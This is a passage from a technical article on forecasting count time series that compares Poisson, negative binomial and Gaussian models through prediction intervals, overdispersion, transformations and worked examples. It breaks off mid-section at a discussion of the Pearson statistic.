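# Forecasting Count Time Series: Negative Binomial, Poisson and Gaussian Models Compared

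## Counts, predictive distributions and the three models

A count time series is a sequence of non-negative whole numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as the infections a health office registers each month, the units of a product a shop sells each day, or the accidents on a road network each week. Forecasters use the past values of the series, and sometimes other variables such as prices or the time of year, to estimate how large the next counts may be. Many standard forecasting tools assume a Gaussian (normal) distribution, which describes quantities that vary on a continuous scale. Other models use distributions over whole numbers, two common ones being the Poisson, whose variance equals its mean, and the negative binomial, whose variance exceeds its mean. The choice of distribution can change the single number a forecaster reports, and it largely determines the width of the range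 reported with that number.

### One month of one series

Between 1969 and 1984, the monthly number of van drivers killed on the roads of Great Britain ranged from 2 to 17. In *tscount*, their guide to an R package for count series, Liboschik, Fokianos and Fried (2017) fitted a Poisson model to the months up to December 1981 and used it to forecast 1982. Their forecast for January was 7.72 deaths.

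That figure is a point forecast, a single number that summarises the forecast. No month can have 7.72 deaths; the number is the mean of a predictive distribution, which gives the probability of every possible future value. A Poisson distribution with mean 7.72 puts 14.4% on seven deaths, 13.9% on eight, 1.3% on two and 0.04% on none. The probability of seven or fewer deaths is 49.3% and of eight or fewer 63.2%, so the median is 8. The most probable value is 7. The mean, median and most probable value are all reasonable point forecasts, and which is best depends on the penalty for error. Homburg, Weiß and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating Approximate Point Forecasting of Count Processes* that the mean minimises the expected squared error and the median the expected absolute error. Someone who has to prepare for bad months would want a high quantile instead. The 95% quantile here is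 13, the smallest value that the outcome has at least a 95% probability of not exceeding.

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. The tscount package offers two ways to build one. The first cuts off 2.5% of the probability at each end, which for January 1982 gives 3 to 14 deaths. The second finds the shortest range with a probability of at least 95%, which gives 3 to 13. The longer range has a probability of 97.0% and the shorter one 95.6%, and removing 13 from the shorter one would lower its probability to 93.2%. Counts are whole numbers, so an interval's probability jumps as its ends move. *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series* (Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis, 2025) gives an example with six possible values in which the set 0 to 2 has a probability of 89%, the set 0 to 3 has 98%, and no set has exactly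 95%.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's intervals, and nominal coverage is the share the intervals are meant to contain. With low counts, even a perfect model's coverage may exceed the nominal level, which is one reason Snyder, Ord and Beaumont (2010), in *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, preferred to compare complete predictive distributions. The lumps of probability at whole numbers also make intervals harder to score. Estimation is another reason coverage differs from the nominal level. The calculation above treats 7.72 as the true mean, although that figure depends on coefficients estimated from 13 years of data. The intervals in tscount also leave out the uncertainty in estimated coefficients.

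### The three distributions

All three distributions have a mean, μ. They differ in the values they allow and in how the variance relates to μ.

The Gaussian has the density

f(y) = exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)) / √(2πσ²)

for every real number y, negative and fractional ones included. Its variance σ² is a free parameter: knowing μ tells one nothing about it.

The Poisson gives probability to 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no upper limit:

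P(Y = y) = exp(−μ) μʸ / y!

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, μ. There is no other parameter to estimate, so the estimate of μ also determines the width of the prediction interval.

The negative binomial covers the same whole numbers. With k for its size parameter and Γ for the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, the formula is

P(Y = y) = Γ(y + k) / (Γ(k) y!) × (k / (k + μ))ᵏ × (μ / (k + μ))ʸ

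The variance of the negative binomial is μ + μ²/k, or μ + αμ² with α = 1/k. Overdispersion means that the variance is larger than the mean, and α is the overdispersion parameter. As α shrinks to zero, the negative binomial approaches the Poisson. The negative binomial arises, among other ways, when the mean of a Poisson distribution varies according to a gamma distribution.

Poisson and negative binomial forecasts are coherent, meaning that they give probability only to values the series can take. Faymonville and colleagues trace the term to Freeland and McCabe (2004). Gaussian forecasts are not coherent, but how much this matters depends on the level of the series. For the van drivers, a Gaussian with mean and variance both 7.72 puts less than 0.3% of its probability below zero, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 13.2, close to the Poisson interval. A Gaussian with mean and variance both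 2 puts about 8% of its probability below zero.

Anyone who moves a negative binomial model from one program to another has to check which parameter each program uses. In the Python library statsmodels, alpha is the α of μ + αμ². In PyMC, another Python library, alpha is the size, which is 1/α. R Documentation's *NegBinomial* uses the size and describes it as "the dispersion parameter", although a larger size means less dispersion. In tscount, φ is the size, and the output labelled "sigmasq" is α, not a Gaussian variance. The R help page *nbinom2 function* describes two versions of the distribution in one package, with overdispersion rising with phi in one and falling with phi in the other. PreliZ's *NegativeBinomial Distribution* gives both variances, μ + μ²/α and μ + αμ², for what it presents as the same α.

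If the mean is 20 and the true α is 0.2, the variance is 100, but entering 0.2 where the program expects a size raises the variance to 2,020. The two conventions agree only at α = 1, which is the default in statsmodels, so a trial run with the default value would not expose the error.

### An equation for the mean, a distribution around it

Most count forecasting models have two parts. The first is an equation for the conditional mean μₜ, the expected count in period t given earlier counts and any predictors. The second is a probability distribution with mean μₜ. Three mean equations cover much of what forecasters use. In all three, yₜ₋₁ is the previous count, and a and b are weights estimated from the data.

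A log-linear regression for monthly data with a yearly season can take this form:

log μₜ = β₀ + β₁ log(yₜ₋₁ + 1) + β₂ cos(2πt/12) + β₃ sin(2πt/12)

The cosine and sine add up to one smooth yearly wave. Including both allows the model to fit the timing of the peak as well as its height. The height of the wave on the log scale is √(β₂² + β₃²), and a height of 0.5 makes the seasonal part of the mean about 2.7 times as large at the peak as at the trough. We add 1 inside the logarithm because zero has no logarithm. Modelling the log of the mean keeps the mean positive and makes effects multiply. Homburg and colleagues simulate from a similar equation that adds a trend and uses the last count relative to the level expected from trend and season.

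The van model is also log-linear, but it uses the count twelve months earlier to account for seasonality. It puts a small weight of 0.087 on the previous month, so eleven deaths instead of five last month would raise this month's forecast by about 6%. Its trend term lowers the mean by 3% a year.

Exponential smoothing is simpler. The new mean is a compromise between the old mean and the latest count:

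μₜ = (1 − a) μₜ₋₁ + a yₜ₋₁

If the mean was 2, the count came out at 5 and a is 0.1, the next mean is 2.3. The level can wander anywhere, which suits a product whose sales rise and fade, but it has an awkward consequence for counts. Snyder and colleagues warn that simulated futures from such a model eventually sink to zero and stay there, because a mean near zero produces zeros and the zeros pull the mean down further. A damped version, which draws the mean back towards a long-run level m, avoids the trap:

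μₜ = (1 − a − b) m + a yₜ₋₁ + b μₜ₋₁

Now write ω for the constant (1 − a − b) m, and the result is the mean equation of an INGARCH(1,1) model:

μₜ = ω + a yₜ₋₁ + b μₜ₋₁

INGARCH stands for integer-valued GARCH, where GARCH is a family of models for the changing variance of financial returns. The name suits the Poisson version because, as *State-Space Representation of INGARCH Models and Their Application in Insurance* (2025) notes, its recursion for the mean is also a recursion for the variance. Larger models in the family add older counts and older means. The constant ω must be positive, a and b must not be negative, and a + b must be below 1 for the series to have a stable long-run mean, which is ω / (1 − a − b). Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives the last count the weight a, the one before it ab, the one before that ab², and so on. This simple form allows only positive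 correlation between neighbouring counts and only predictors that raise the mean, whereas the log-linear equation has neither limit.

Each of these equations can be combined with any of the three distributions. Given μₜ, the next count is Poisson with mean μₜ, negative binomial with mean μₜ and overdispersion α, or Gaussian with mean μₜ and variance σ². Snyder and colleagues used the same smoothing equations with both the Poisson and the negative binomial to model monthly demand for 1,046 car parts. Forecasters who choose the Gaussian mostly use SARIMA, a Gaussian time series model with autoregressive, differencing, moving-average and seasonal terms. Its mean is a linear function of past values and past forecast errors. Simple exponential smoothing with Gaussian errors belongs to the same family.

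Liboschik and colleagues fitted the same equation for the mean with a Poisson and with a negative binomial distribution, using campylobacter infections reported every 28 days in the north of Québec. The mean is 3.32, plus 0.37 times the last count, plus 0.22 times the mean thirteen periods (about a year) earlier, plus terms for two unusual events. Both fits gave identical means and the same mean squared error, 16.51. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the observed count, averaged 2.750 for the Poisson and 2.722 for the negative binomial, where lower is better. The estimated α was only 0.03, which raises the variance at a mean of 10 from 10 to about 13.

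The means match exactly partly because tscount estimates the coefficients of the mean as if the data were Poisson, and only then estimates α. A routine that alternates between the two estimates until they converge, such as glm.nb in R, can produce slightly different coefficients and therefore slightly different point forecasts.

A negative binomial with mean μₜ can have a variance of μ + αμ², if the size parameter stays fixed as the mean changes, or a variance proportional to the mean, if the ratio of the two stays fixed. *Tobit models for count time series* (2024) describes the proportional version as a Poisson INGARCH model with its conditional variance multiplied by a constant. In *Forecasting emergency department arrivals using INGARCH models*, Reboredo, Barba-Queiruga and colleagues (2023) fitted both versions to daily arrivals at a hospital in Santiago de Compostela, which averaged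 about 400 patients a day. At that mean, the estimates imply a variance of about 1,080 for both versions. At a mean of 300, they imply about 680 with a fixed size and 810 with a fixed ratio. The two models fitted the data almost equally well, so the choice makes a noticeable difference only when a series ranges widely. From here on, "negative binomial" means the version with variance μ + αμ².

### Overdispersed around which mean?

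In a Poisson INGARCH model, the conditional variance in each period equals the conditional mean, μₜ, but the counts pooled across periods are overdispersed because movement in μₜ adds to the overall variance. The variance formula that Reboredo and colleagues use for the INGARCH(1,1) gives a ratio of overall variance to overall mean of 1 + a² / (1 − (a + b)²), which is 1.47 when a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. So a forecaster who finds that the raw variance of a series is one and a half times its mean has not shown that the Poisson is wrong for forecasting it, because a good mean equation may account for all of the excess.

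Similarly, the predictive distribution of a Poisson INGARCH model is Poisson one step ahead but not two steps ahead, because the count in between is still unknown and affects the next mean. If the weight on the last count is 0.37 and both expected counts are 10, the variance two steps ahead is 10 + 0.37² × 10, about 11.4. Such distributions seldom have a simple formula, so Liboschik and colleagues run the fitted model forward many times and take the quantiles from the simulated counts.

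### INAR, where mean and distribution come together

Not every count model splits so neatly into two parts. The INAR model (integer-valued autoregressive) starts from a story about how the counts arise. In its simplest form, which McKenzie (1985) and Al-Osh and Alzaid (1987) introduced, it reads

yₜ = p ∘ yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The ring stands for binomial thinning, an operation that *Joint semi-parametric INAR bootstrap inference for model coefficients and innovation distribution* (2025) credits to Steutel and van Harn (1979). Each of the yₜ₋₁ units remains in the next period with probability p, independently of the others, and thinning counts those that remain. The result is always a whole number, whereas multiplying by p could give a fraction. The model then adds new arrivals εₜ, which often follow a Poisson distribution. For example, the patients on a ward today are those who stayed from yesterday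 plus those newly admitted.

Suppose there were 5 units last month, each stays with probability 0.4, and new arrivals are Poisson with mean 3. In this INAR model, the expected count is 0.4 × 5 + 3 = 5. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 5 for the survivors plus 3 for the arrivals, or 4.2 in total. A Poisson INGARCH model with the same mean equation, 3 + 0.4yₜ₋₁, also forecasts 5, but with a variance of 5. Over the long run, the INAR series has a variance equal to its mean, 5, while the INGARCH series has a variance of about 6. Two models can therefore give the same one-step mean forecasts but different variances, even when neither uses a negative binomial distribution. In the INAR model, the assumptions about survival and arrivals determine the distribution as well as the mean. For practical work, Liboschik and colleagues prefer the two-part models because these handle predictors and negative correlation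 more easily.

In the exponential smoothing model of Harvey and Fernandes (1989), which Snyder and colleagues examine, the predictive distribution is negative binomial, and the smoothing weight a also determines its spread. Once the series is long enough, the variance is μ / (1 − a), where μ is the mean. A weight of 0.2 therefore makes the variance 1.25 times the mean, regardless of how dispersed the data are.

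### The variances at means of 2 and 20

How much the three distributions differ depends on the level of the series. Suppose a seasonal product has expected sales of 2 in a quiet month and 20 in a busy one, with equal numbers of quiet and busy months, and its counts are negative binomial with α = 0.2. Fitting a Gaussian model with the correct means and a single σ² to a long run of these data would give σ² = 51.4, the average of the two true variances.

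| Model | Variance at μ = 2 | 95% interval at μ = 2 | Variance at μ = 20 | 95% interval at μ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2 | 0 to 5 | 20 | 12 to 29 |
| Negative binomial, α = 0.2 | 2.8 | 0 to 6 | 100 | 5 to 43 |
| Gaussian, σ² = 51.4 | 51.4 | −12 to 16 | 51.4 | 6 to 34 |

In the quiet months, the upper ends of the Poisson and negative binomial intervals differ by a single unit, but in the busy months the negative binomial interval is more than twice as wide. The ratio of the negative binomial variance to the Poisson variance is 1 + αμ, so the difference between the models depends on the product of overdispersion and mean, which is 0.4 in the quiet months and 4 in the busy ones. A small α can therefore make a Poisson forecast much worse on a series with large counts, while a fairly large α may have almost no noticeable effect on a series that stays around 1.

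At a mean of 2, the Gaussian interval is mostly useless, with a lower end far below zero and an upper end nearly three times too high. At a mean of 20, it is closer to the truth than the Poisson interval, but because it is symmetric, its upper end is only 34, compared with 43 for the negative binomial. Much of the error comes from using one σ² for months that differ tenfold in level. If the counts were truly Poisson and σ² were 20 in the busy months, the Gaussian interval would run from 11.2 to 28.8, almost the same as the Poisson's 12 to 29.

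## The case for Gaussian models

Gaussian models treat counts as continuous, so they can forecast 31.6 hospital discharges. Forecasters who use them believe that the error from allowing fractions is small once counts are reasonably large, and that the trend, the season and the link with recent values affect a forecast much more. SARIMA and exponential smoothing handle all three. If the spread of a series grows with its level, the forecaster can often even out the spread by taking square roots or logarithms before fitting the model.

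### How large is large enough?

A Poisson count with a mean of 20 has the same distribution as the sum of 20 independent Poisson counts with a mean of 1. The central limit theorem therefore implies that the Poisson distribution approaches a normal one as its mean grows. Skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a normal distribution, equals 1/√μ for a Poisson distribution with mean μ, which is 0.32 at a mean of 10 and 0.10 at a mean of 100.

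The Gaussian already approximates the Poisson well at a mean of 10. A Gaussian with mean and variance 10 has a 95% interval from 3.8 to 16.2, and a Poisson count with that mean falls inside it 96.3% of the time. Less than 0.1% of the Gaussian's probability lies below zero. Acosta, Soldevila and colleagues (2026) use a mean of at least 10 as their rule of thumb in *Modelling Hepatitis B virus related hospital discharges in Spain*. The textbook chapter *Time series of counts* gives a more cautious example, a shop that never has fewer than 100 customers a day, where it makes no perceivable difference that the counts are whole numbers. For forecasting, the relevant mean is the conditional one. *Near-Unit-Root Theory for Affine Processes* (2026) shows for an autoregressive Poisson model that the next count is approximately Gaussian if the last one was large.

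The negative binomial does not become normal as its mean μ grows unless its size parameter 1/α grows too. Its skewness is (1 + 2αμ) / √(μ(1 + αμ)), which never falls below 2√α. For α = 0.2, the skewness is 0.90 at a mean of 20 and 0.89 at a mean of 200. It persists because the gamma variation in the underlying Poisson mean does not average out as counts grow.

A Gaussian interval can have nearly correct overall coverage despite this asymmetry. With a mean of 20 and α = 0.2, the negative binomial variance is 100, and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a 95% interval from 0.4 to 39.6. That interval contains 95.6% of negative binomial outcomes, but 4.4% lie above it and only 0.03% below, instead of 2.5% on each side. Anyone who planned for the upper limit would run short in almost twice as many months as intended.

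### Trends, seasons and software

The yearly wave in the log-linear regression described earlier has the same shape every year, but SARIMA lets the seasonal pattern drift. Seasonal differencing subtracts the value twelve months earlier, so the model forecasts the change from the same month last year. A seasonal moving-average term controls how much of last year's forecast error carries over into this year's forecast. Exponential smoothing achieves a similar result by updating its seasonal effects after each observation. Akram, Hyndman and Ord (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, work with a family of 30 such models, which combine five kinds of trend, three kinds of season and two kinds of error.

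Researchers who prefer count distributions also use Gaussian models. Briët, Amerasinghe and Vounatsou (2013), in *Generalized Seasonal Autoregressive Integrated Moving Average Models for Count Data*, built a negative binomial counterpart of SARIMA for malaria cases in Sri Lanka. They fitted Gaussian models first to choose which lags to include, because fitting many negative binomial candidates by simulation would have taken too much computing.

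However, the tools were not designed for series that have a floor, and this becomes a bigger problem at longer forecast horizons. Akram and colleagues compared 95% intervals for a positive series at a level of 100, with errors of about 32% of the level and a smoothing weight of 0.8. One step ahead, the Gaussian interval was 38 to 162, while two lognormal models gave 54 to 186 and 52 to 175. Ten steps ahead, the Gaussian interval was −61 to 261, while the lognormal ones were 15 to 657 and 14 to 326. They concluded that the Gaussian approximation is adequate for estimation and one-step forecasts, but that its intervals become progressively less reasonable at longer horizons.

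Some popular models combine additive Gaussian errors with multiplicative seasonality. They update their seasonal effects by dividing an error by the current level. A Gaussian level can come arbitrarily close to zero, so this ratio has no finite variance. For monthly data, forecasts 14 or more months ahead have infinite variance. A forecaster may never notice the problem if the series is far above zero.

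### Fitting the mean with the wrong distribution

Users of Gaussian models have a good answer to the charge that their errors are not really normal. With a constant σ², maximising the Gaussian likelihood is the same as minimising the squared errors. For a count Y with conditional mean μ and any forecast m,

E[(Y − m)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − m)²

The first term does not depend on m, and the second is smallest at m = μ. This is true whatever the shape of the distribution. Given enough data from a stable series and a mean equation of the right form, the estimates therefore approach the true coefficients whether the counts are Gaussian, Poisson or negative binomial. Statisticians call this method quasi-maximum likelihood because it maximizes a likelihood that may assume the wrong distribution.

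Least squares loses some precision because it gives every month equal weight, although months with large counts are noisier. For the seasonal product described earlier, an efficient fit would weight each month by one over its variance, giving a quiet month about 36 times the weight of a busy one. *Two-stage weighted least squares estimator of multivariate non-negative observation-driven models* (2023) describes a remedy that Aknouche and Francq proposed for single series. The forecaster fits the mean equation once, uses the fitted means to compute a working variance for each period, and then fits again with each squared error divided by that variance. In the autoregressive process of *Near-Unit-Root Theory for Affine Processes*, a weighted least squares fit has the same large-sample behaviour as a Poisson fit, under a condition on the parameters. So a forecaster who fits a Gaussian model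 with sensible weights need not lose much precision in estimating the mean.

Consistency applies to the estimated mean equation, not to the interval. The interval's width depends on the variance and its ends on the shape of the distribution, and the equation above specifies neither. In the same seasonal example, the Gaussian model had the right means but still gave a useless interval for quiet months.

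### Square roots and logarithms

A transformation tackles the unequal variances directly. *VSS-Hi-C*, a paper on genomic data, sets out the standard derivation, which begins by approximating a smooth function g near the mean by a straight line:

g(Y) ≈ g(μ) + g′(μ)(Y − μ)

The variance of g(Y) is then about g′(μ)² times the variance of Y. For the variance of g(Y) to stay constant, the slope g′(μ) must be inversely proportional to the standard deviation of Y.

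A Poisson count with mean μ has standard deviation √μ, so a transformation that keeps its variance roughly constant must have a slope proportional to 1/√μ. The square root has slope 1/(2√μ), so the variance of √Y is about μ × 1/(4μ) = 1/4, whatever the mean. The square root also works if the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean, although the constant is then larger than 1/4. If the variance is αμ², the standard deviation is proportional to μ, so the slope must be proportional to 1/μ. The logarithm has this slope, and the variance of log Y is about α.

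The negative binomial variance, μ + αμ², is roughly proportional to the mean when the mean is low and to its square when the mean is high. *Comparison of transformations for single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber, 2023) gives the transformation that stabilizes this variance, acosh(2αy + 1)/√α, and a simpler substitute, log(y + 1/(4α)). Both require a value for α, so a forecaster who wants the best transformation has to estimate the same parameter as one who fits a negative binomial model.

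The Box-Cox family, (y^λ − 1)/λ, includes both remedies, with λ = 1/2 giving a rescaled square root and λ = 0 defined as the logarithm. Software can choose λ from the data, but another textbook chapter, *Transformations and adjustments*, recommends a simple value because forecasts are not very sensitive to λ. The chapter also warns that a transformation that barely changes the point forecasts can greatly change the intervals.

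The straight-line approximation fails when counts are small. For a Poisson count Y, the variance of √Y is 0.26 at a mean of 10, close to the approximate value of 0.25, but 0.40 at a mean of 1 and 0.09 at a mean of 0.1. Anscombe's refinement, which adds 3/8 to the count before taking the root, removes the largest part of the error at moderate means. Garg, Bohra and colleagues (2017) note in *Reconstruction Error Bounds for Compressed Sensing under Poisson or Poisson-Gaussian Noise* that these approximations improve as the mean grows beyond 4. Warton (2018) proved in *Why you cannot transform your way out of trouble for small counts* that, under broad assumptions, the variance after any transformation becomes proportional to the mean as counts shrink. Warton's rule of thumb is that no transformation can be expected to stabilise the variance if many predicted counts are below one.

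### Back from the log scale

Suppose a Gaussian model forecasts the log of next month's count, with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The exponential of 3.0 is 20.1, which is the median on the original scale because half the probability on the log scale lies below 3.0 and the exponential function keeps values in order. The distribution on the original scale is lognormal, and its mean is exp(3.0 + 0.5²/2) = 22.8, about 13% above the median.

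The interval remains valid after back-transformation because its ends are quantiles too: exp(3.0 ± 0.98) gives 7.5 to 53.5, with the same probability inside. The median may also suit a forecaster who is judged on absolute error. However, R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) points out that means, unlike medians, add up across series. Summing twelve monthly median forecasts of 20.1 would put the yearly total 32 units below its expected value.

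More (2022), in *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models*, found this bias in every kind of model tried at Amazon. Linear regression, ARIMA with predictors, tree-based models and neural networks were all fitted to transformed sales, and all persistently under-forecast device sales. A single multiplier computed from the residuals removed at most half the bias, because products with high sales needed a larger correction. In one case the right multiplier was 1.14 for some fairly low predictions and 2.53 for the highest. Fitting raw sales by least squares was still consistently worse than taking logs, so it is better to correct the log model than to drop it. The R package fable makes a correction automatically, as its guide *Forecasting with transformations* explains.

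Transforming back from the square root introduces much less bias. If √Y has mean m and variance s², the mean of Y is exactly m² + s². For Poisson counts s² is about 1/4, so squaring the forecast of √Y understates the mean of Y by about a quarter of a unit, whether the mean is 10 or 1,000.

### Zeros, negative bounds and fractions

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so analysts who use a log transform add a constant c to every count. The choice of c determines how far zero lies from the other counts on the log scale. With c = 1, zero is as far from one as one is from three. With c = 0.01, zero is as far from one as one is from 102, so a single month with a count of zero becomes an extreme outlier.

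In a Poisson series with a constant mean of 3, about one month in twenty is zero. Averaging log(y + c) over a long run, taking the exponential and subtracting c gives 2.6 if c = 1 and 2.1 if c = 0.01. The true mean and median are both 3. Back-transformation is usually said to give the median, but this requires a symmetric distribution on the log scale, which this series does not have. Under Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber's formula, c = 1 suits data with α = 0.25, and c = 0.01 suits data with α = 25, which is extraordinarily high dispersion. For their malaria series, Briët and colleagues estimated a constant of 0.0251 and a Box-Cox power of 0.249 from the data. On that scale the step from zero to one is still more than three times the step from one to two.

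Negative bounds are easier to fix, by replacing them with zero. This doesn't change the coverage, because counts are never negative, but it also leaves the upper bound where it was. In the ten-step example from Akram and colleagues, the repaired interval is 0 to 261, so its upper bound is still below the lognormal bounds of 326 and 657. Cutting off the negative part of the whole distribution and rescaling the rest raises the upper bound, but it also raises the mean, from 2 to 2.23 for a Gaussian with variance 2. For simulated series, Akram and colleagues accept imposing a floor or discarding the paths that go negative only if violations are infrequent, because frequent violations are a sign that the model is wrong.

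Rounding a Gaussian forecast works better than its reputation suggests, provided the forecaster rounds the distribution and not the point forecast. The forecast becomes coherent if we assign all the Gaussian probability below 0.5 to zero, the probability between 0.5 and 1.5 to one, and so on. With a mean and variance of 2, the rounded Gaussian gives a 14.4% probability of zero and a 3.9% probability of five or more, compared with 13.5% and 5.3% for the Poisson. Rounding the point forecast can be badly misleading. If a product sells an average of 0.4 units a month, the rounded forecast is zero every month, even though expected sales for the year are 4.8 units.

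### Hepatitis B discharges in Spain

Acosta and colleagues offer a modern defence of the Gaussian approach. They studied 6,743 hospital discharges for liver cancer and cirrhosis related to chronic hepatitis B between 2005 and 2021. Monthly totals ranged from 10 to 55 and averaged about 33. They took square roots of the totals, fitted a SARIMA model with six autoregressive terms, one seasonal difference and one seasonal moving-average term to the data up to 2020, and then forecast 2021. A second version added terms for five outlying months, two of them in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

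They argue that monthly counts of at least 10 are close enough to normal, that taking the square root of the counts evens out the variance, and that quasi-maximum likelihood estimates remain consistent even if the errors are not Gaussian. They add that count models such as INGARCH can have trouble converging on samples of this kind, but they did not fit one, so this claim is untested on their data.

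The point forecasts support the Gaussian models. The mean absolute percentage error for 2021 was 23.4% without the outlier terms and 13.9% with them. If the counts were Poisson with a mean of about 32, a forecaster who knew that mean exactly would expect an error of about 15%, so a count model could have improved little on the Gaussian forecasts. The noise variance on the square-root scale also supports them. It would be about 0.25 under pure Poisson variation, and the estimates were 0.388 without the outlier terms and 0.272 with them. Multiplying these estimates by four gives count variances of roughly 1.6 and 1.1 times the mean. Apart from a few exceptional months, the series behaved much as the square-root transformation assumes.

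Acosta and colleagues claim consistency only if the conditional mean and variance are correctly specified. On the square-root scale, that mean is the mean of √Y. Squaring it understates the expected number of discharges by the noise variance, which here is less than half a discharge a month and can be ignored. The error could be much larger for a log model with noisy data.

The approach seemed to fail only for cirrhosis. The counts ranged from 1 to 29 and were falling, and the error was about 49% with or without outlier terms. The published interval width and noise variance imply forecasts of about six a month or fewer for 2021, below the rule of thumb. But the Gaussian assumption may not be the cause. Even a forecaster who knew that a Poisson count had a mean of 6 would expect a percentage error of about 46%, excluding months with no cases, because a miss of three is half of six. Evidence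 against Gaussian models at low counts therefore has to come from direct comparisons with count models.

The intervals are the weakest part of the case for Gaussian models. Adding the outlier terms reduced their average width from 27.6 to 22.8 discharges, which Acosta and colleagues treat as an improvement. But a narrower interval is better only if it still contains the stated share of outcomes, and they don't report coverage. One test year would have been too short to establish it, because even a perfect 95% interval has only a 54% chance of containing all twelve months. The narrower interval also makes no allowance for another exceptional month. There were five in sixteen years, or 2.6% of months, and at that rate they could account for about half of the 5% of misses that a 95% interval permits.

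## The case for the Poisson model

In a Poisson model the mean also fixes the variance, so a forecaster doesn't have to estimate σ² separately, as a Gaussian model requires. The choice of a Poisson model can also be justified by a mechanism that produces such counts. Even if the variance differs from the mean, the model can still estimate the mean correctly.

### Independent events at a known rate

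Suppose N customers visit a shop in a day, and each buys one unit of a product with probability p, independently of the others. Sales then follow a binomial distribution with mean Np and variance Np(1 − p). If p is small, the variance is almost equal to the mean, and the whole distribution is close to a Poisson with mean μ = Np. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, give a limit on the error. The absolute differences between the two distributions, summed over all possible counts, are at most 2Np². With 200 customers and a purchase probability of 1%, this limit is 0.04, so the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event differ by at most two percentage points.

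Even if customers differ, with customer i buying with probability pᵢ, the variance is μ − Σpᵢ², which stays close to the mean μ unless some of the probabilities are large. To halve the variance at a mean of 2, the shop would have to know, for example, that all its sales will come from four customers who each buy with probability one half. Tichy and colleagues conclude that personal data could rarely make a grocery forecast much more precise than a Poisson forecast.

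Independence is a more fragile assumption. If every pair of the 200 customers had a correlation of just 0.005 in whether they buy, perhaps because they all respond to the same weather, the variance would be about twice the mean. Uncertainty about N or p also raises the variance relative to the mean, as do customers who buy several units at once. Bathroom tiles are an extreme case, because a shop may sell none of a particular tile for weeks and then enough for a whole room. At the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, single purchases account for about 87.5% of items sold, pairs for 9.8% and triplets for 1.5%. If customers otherwise behave independently, those figures imply a variance at least 1.16 times the mean, a fairly small departure from the Poisson.

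When a Poisson mechanism is plausible, the forecaster can avoid estimating dispersion from a short series, which is hard to do well. In 24 independent Poisson counts with the same mean, the ratio of the sample variance to the sample mean has a standard error of about 0.29. About 15% of such series have a ratio of 1.3 or more by chance. At a mean of 5, a ratio of 1.3 corresponds to an α of 0.06, which would make the intervals about 14% too wide. Assuming a Poisson distribution avoids this error but makes the intervals too narrow if the counts really are overdispersed.

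### Estimating the mean when the counts are not Poisson

For a count Y, the Poisson log-likelihood of a candidate mean m is Y log m − m, plus a term that does not involve m. If the true mean is μ, the expected value of Y log m − m is μ log m − m, and its slope, μ/m − 1, is zero only at m = μ. The calculation uses only the mean of Y, so the result does not depend on the shape of the distribution, as with least squares.

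For a series whose mean equation has coefficients θ, maximising the Poisson likelihood means solving this estimating equation, with one such equation for each coefficient:

Σₜ [(yₜ − μₜ(θ)) / μₜ(θ)] × ∂μₜ(θ)/∂θ = 0

Poisson maximum likelihood estimates θ by solving Σₜ [(yₜ − μₜ)/μₜ] ∂μₜ/∂θ = 0. If μₜ(θ) is the true conditional mean, every term in this sum has an expected value of zero given the past, whether or not the counts are Poisson. Least squares solves the same equation without the division by μₜ. Dividing by μₜ gives less weight to errors in periods with high means, which is the right weighting when the variance is proportional to the mean. In a log-linear regression, the derivative is μₜ times the predictor xₜ, so the means cancel and the equation becomes Σₜ (yₜ − μₜ)xₜ = 0. If the regression has a separate indicator for each calendar month, the fitted means for each calendar month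 add up to the observed total for that month.

Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, showed that pseudo maximum likelihood gives consistent estimates in Poisson models with specification errors, without any assumption about the distribution of the disturbances. Ahmad and Francq (2016), in *Poisson QMLE of Count Time Series Models*, gave conditions under which the Poisson estimates are also consistent for count time series, and applied the results to INAR and INGARCH models. They also addressed the case where a model's weights cannot be negative and the true weight on a past count is zero. The estimate of that weight can then only err upwards, so the usual normal approximation fails and a test of whether the weight is zero needs a different distribution.

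The consistency guarantee depends on a correct mean equation. In *Mixed Time Series Quasi-Likelihood Models for Uncovering Covid-19 Viral Load and Mortality* (2026), which models a continuous series and a count series together, the key assumption for consistency is again that the mean functions are correct. If a forecaster leaves seasonality out of the mean equation, more data will not correct the omission.

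Even with the right mean equation, the usual Poisson standard errors are too small for overdispersed counts. With a constant mean of 20 and α = 0.2, the variance is 100 instead of 20, so the true standard error of the estimated mean is 2.2 times the one from the Poisson formula. The estimating equation also doesn't specify the predictive distribution. Liboschik and colleagues point out that their method can estimate the coefficients for any mixed Poisson distribution (a Poisson whose mean varies at random), but that prediction intervals require choosing a specific one. For the seasonal product described earlier, Poisson quasi-likelihood would estimate the busy-month mean correctly with enough data, but a Poisson interval around it would still be less than half as wide as it should be.

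### A seasonal series that only looks overdispersed

A season can make Poisson counts look overdispersed, just as the moving mean of an INGARCH model can. For Poisson counts, the overall variance has two parts:

Var(Y) = average of μₜ + variance of μₜ

Suppose monthly counts are Poisson, with expected values from January to December of 2, 2, 4, 8, 14, 20, 22, 20, 14, 8, 4 and 2. These expected values have a mean of 10 and a variance of 54. Over many years, the counts have a mean of 10 and a variance of 64, more than six times the mean, although every count comes from a Poisson distribution.

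An analyst who ignored the season and fitted a negative binomial with a constant mean would find α = 0.54 and a 95% interval of 0 to 30 for every month. The correct Poisson intervals are 0 to 5 in January and 13 to 32 in July. The constant interval is far too wide in winter, yet about 4% of July counts exceed its upper end. The extra parameter lets the model fit the pooled counts reasonably well, but the model still forecasts individual months poorly.

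A better check compares each squared error with the fitted mean for the same period. The Pearson statistic adds up these ratios:

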